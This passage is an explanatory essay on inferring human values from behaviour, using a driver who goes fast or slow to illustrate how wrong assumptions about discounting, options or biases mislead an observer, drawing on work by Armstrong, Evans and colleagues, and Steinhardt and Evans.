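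A wrong discount factor can do more damage. The impatient driver is heading home to a dinner worth 60 units, discounts by 1 percent a minute and is indifferent to speed. With the usual noise, this driver goes fast on about 84 percent of trips. An observer who knows the value of the dinner and the cost of fuel and risk, but assumes no discounting, has to attribute the hurry to a liking for speed of 4.6 units a trip, not far below Driver A's 6. If the same observer assumes 2 percent a minute, they expect more fast trips than the driver makes and infer a dislike of speed of about 2 units. An error of one percentage point is therefore enough to make an indifferent driver appear to clearly like or dislike speed. Recording more trips home would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

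Errors about what a person can do may also be serious. Skalse and Abate cite 2020 work by Freedman and colleagues that found misjudging the available options can be catastrophic for the inference in some cases. The driver stuck in the fast lane is a mild example.

### Telling what a driver wants from how they go wrong

In a post in the same series as Steinhardt and Evans's, Armstrong argues that an observer can't learn both the driver's biases and the reward function from behaviour alone, however much of it they see.

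He calls the process that turns a reward function into behaviour a planner. A planner may be rational, or biased in any way at all. The observer is looking for a planner and a reward function that together produce the driver's behaviour, and many pairs do. For a driver who hurries to meetings and drives slowly on free days, they include these:

- The driver plans reasonably well, with some human failings, and wants to be on time.
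- The driver is perfectly rational and gets a reward for doing exactly what they do in each situation.
- The driver is perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option by their own standards, and has the opposite reward function.
- The driver wants nothing, and their planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.

Each pair reproduces what the driver would do in every possible circumstance, so a free day, a train or a ferry road can't help us tell the pairs apart.

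Armstrong proves that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, where simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A short fixed program can use the sensible pair to work out everything the driver does. Another short addition can turn that behaviour into a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the driver does and 0 for anything else, which produces the perfectly rational pair. Two minus signs turn this into the anti-rational pair. A planner that ignores the reward and outputs the behaviour gives the driver who wants nothing. The shortest program for each of these pairs is therefore at most a fixed amount longer than the one for the sensible pair, however complicated the driver is, and may be shorter.

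Skalse and Abate describe a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann with similar results. If a method learns the reward function and the planner together from one stream of behaviour, and prefers pairs that are simple as a whole, it will always have degenerate solutions like these.

Armstrong also gives a less extreme example, a device that presses one button until an outsider intervenes and then switches to another. The intervention may have overridden the device's preferences, removed a constraint that kept it from acting on them, or changed them. Similarly, suppose a driver goes fast alone and slowly with a passenger. The driver may like speed but be held back by the passenger, dislike speed but hurry alone out of a bad habit, or enjoy speed only when alone.

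An editor's note to the post points out that the proof applies to this particular measure of simplicity and doesn't clearly extend to the ways machine-learning methods usually favour simple models. The editor still takes the proof as a sign that those approaches would fail too.

The usual reply is to add assumptions about people. Evans and colleagues consider only agents who are roughly rational apart from false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, which excludes the anti-rational driver. In one of their examples, a person out for a meal ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that leaves out temptation implies that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because on one walk the person seems to have set out for the café and given in to temptation on the way.

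Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar walks, and the explanations they rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This suggests that people already make the model's assumptions about each other. Those assumptions could still be wrong, since people can misjudge other drivers.

Predicting someone's behaviour correctly in every circumstance may not be enough to establish what they value. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about his health. The theory that he values smoking would predict his behaviour well in a wide range of circumstances, but they don't think this shows that he values it. Similarly, a driver who speeds out of habit and wishes they didn't would go fast on free days and on the ferry road, and every test of behaviour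 would classify them as A.

Steinhardt and Evans mention that it could also help to assume people's choices come closer to their values when they take time, get advice or try out the options first. An observer could ask the driver to set a speed limiter the evening before a free day, and show them the arrival time at each speed. A driver who sets it to 90 and regularly overrides it in the morning probably has a habit they would like to break. This conclusion depends on trusting the evening's choice more than the morning's. Steinhardt and Evans say it is still hard to turn such ideas into workable and safe algorithms.
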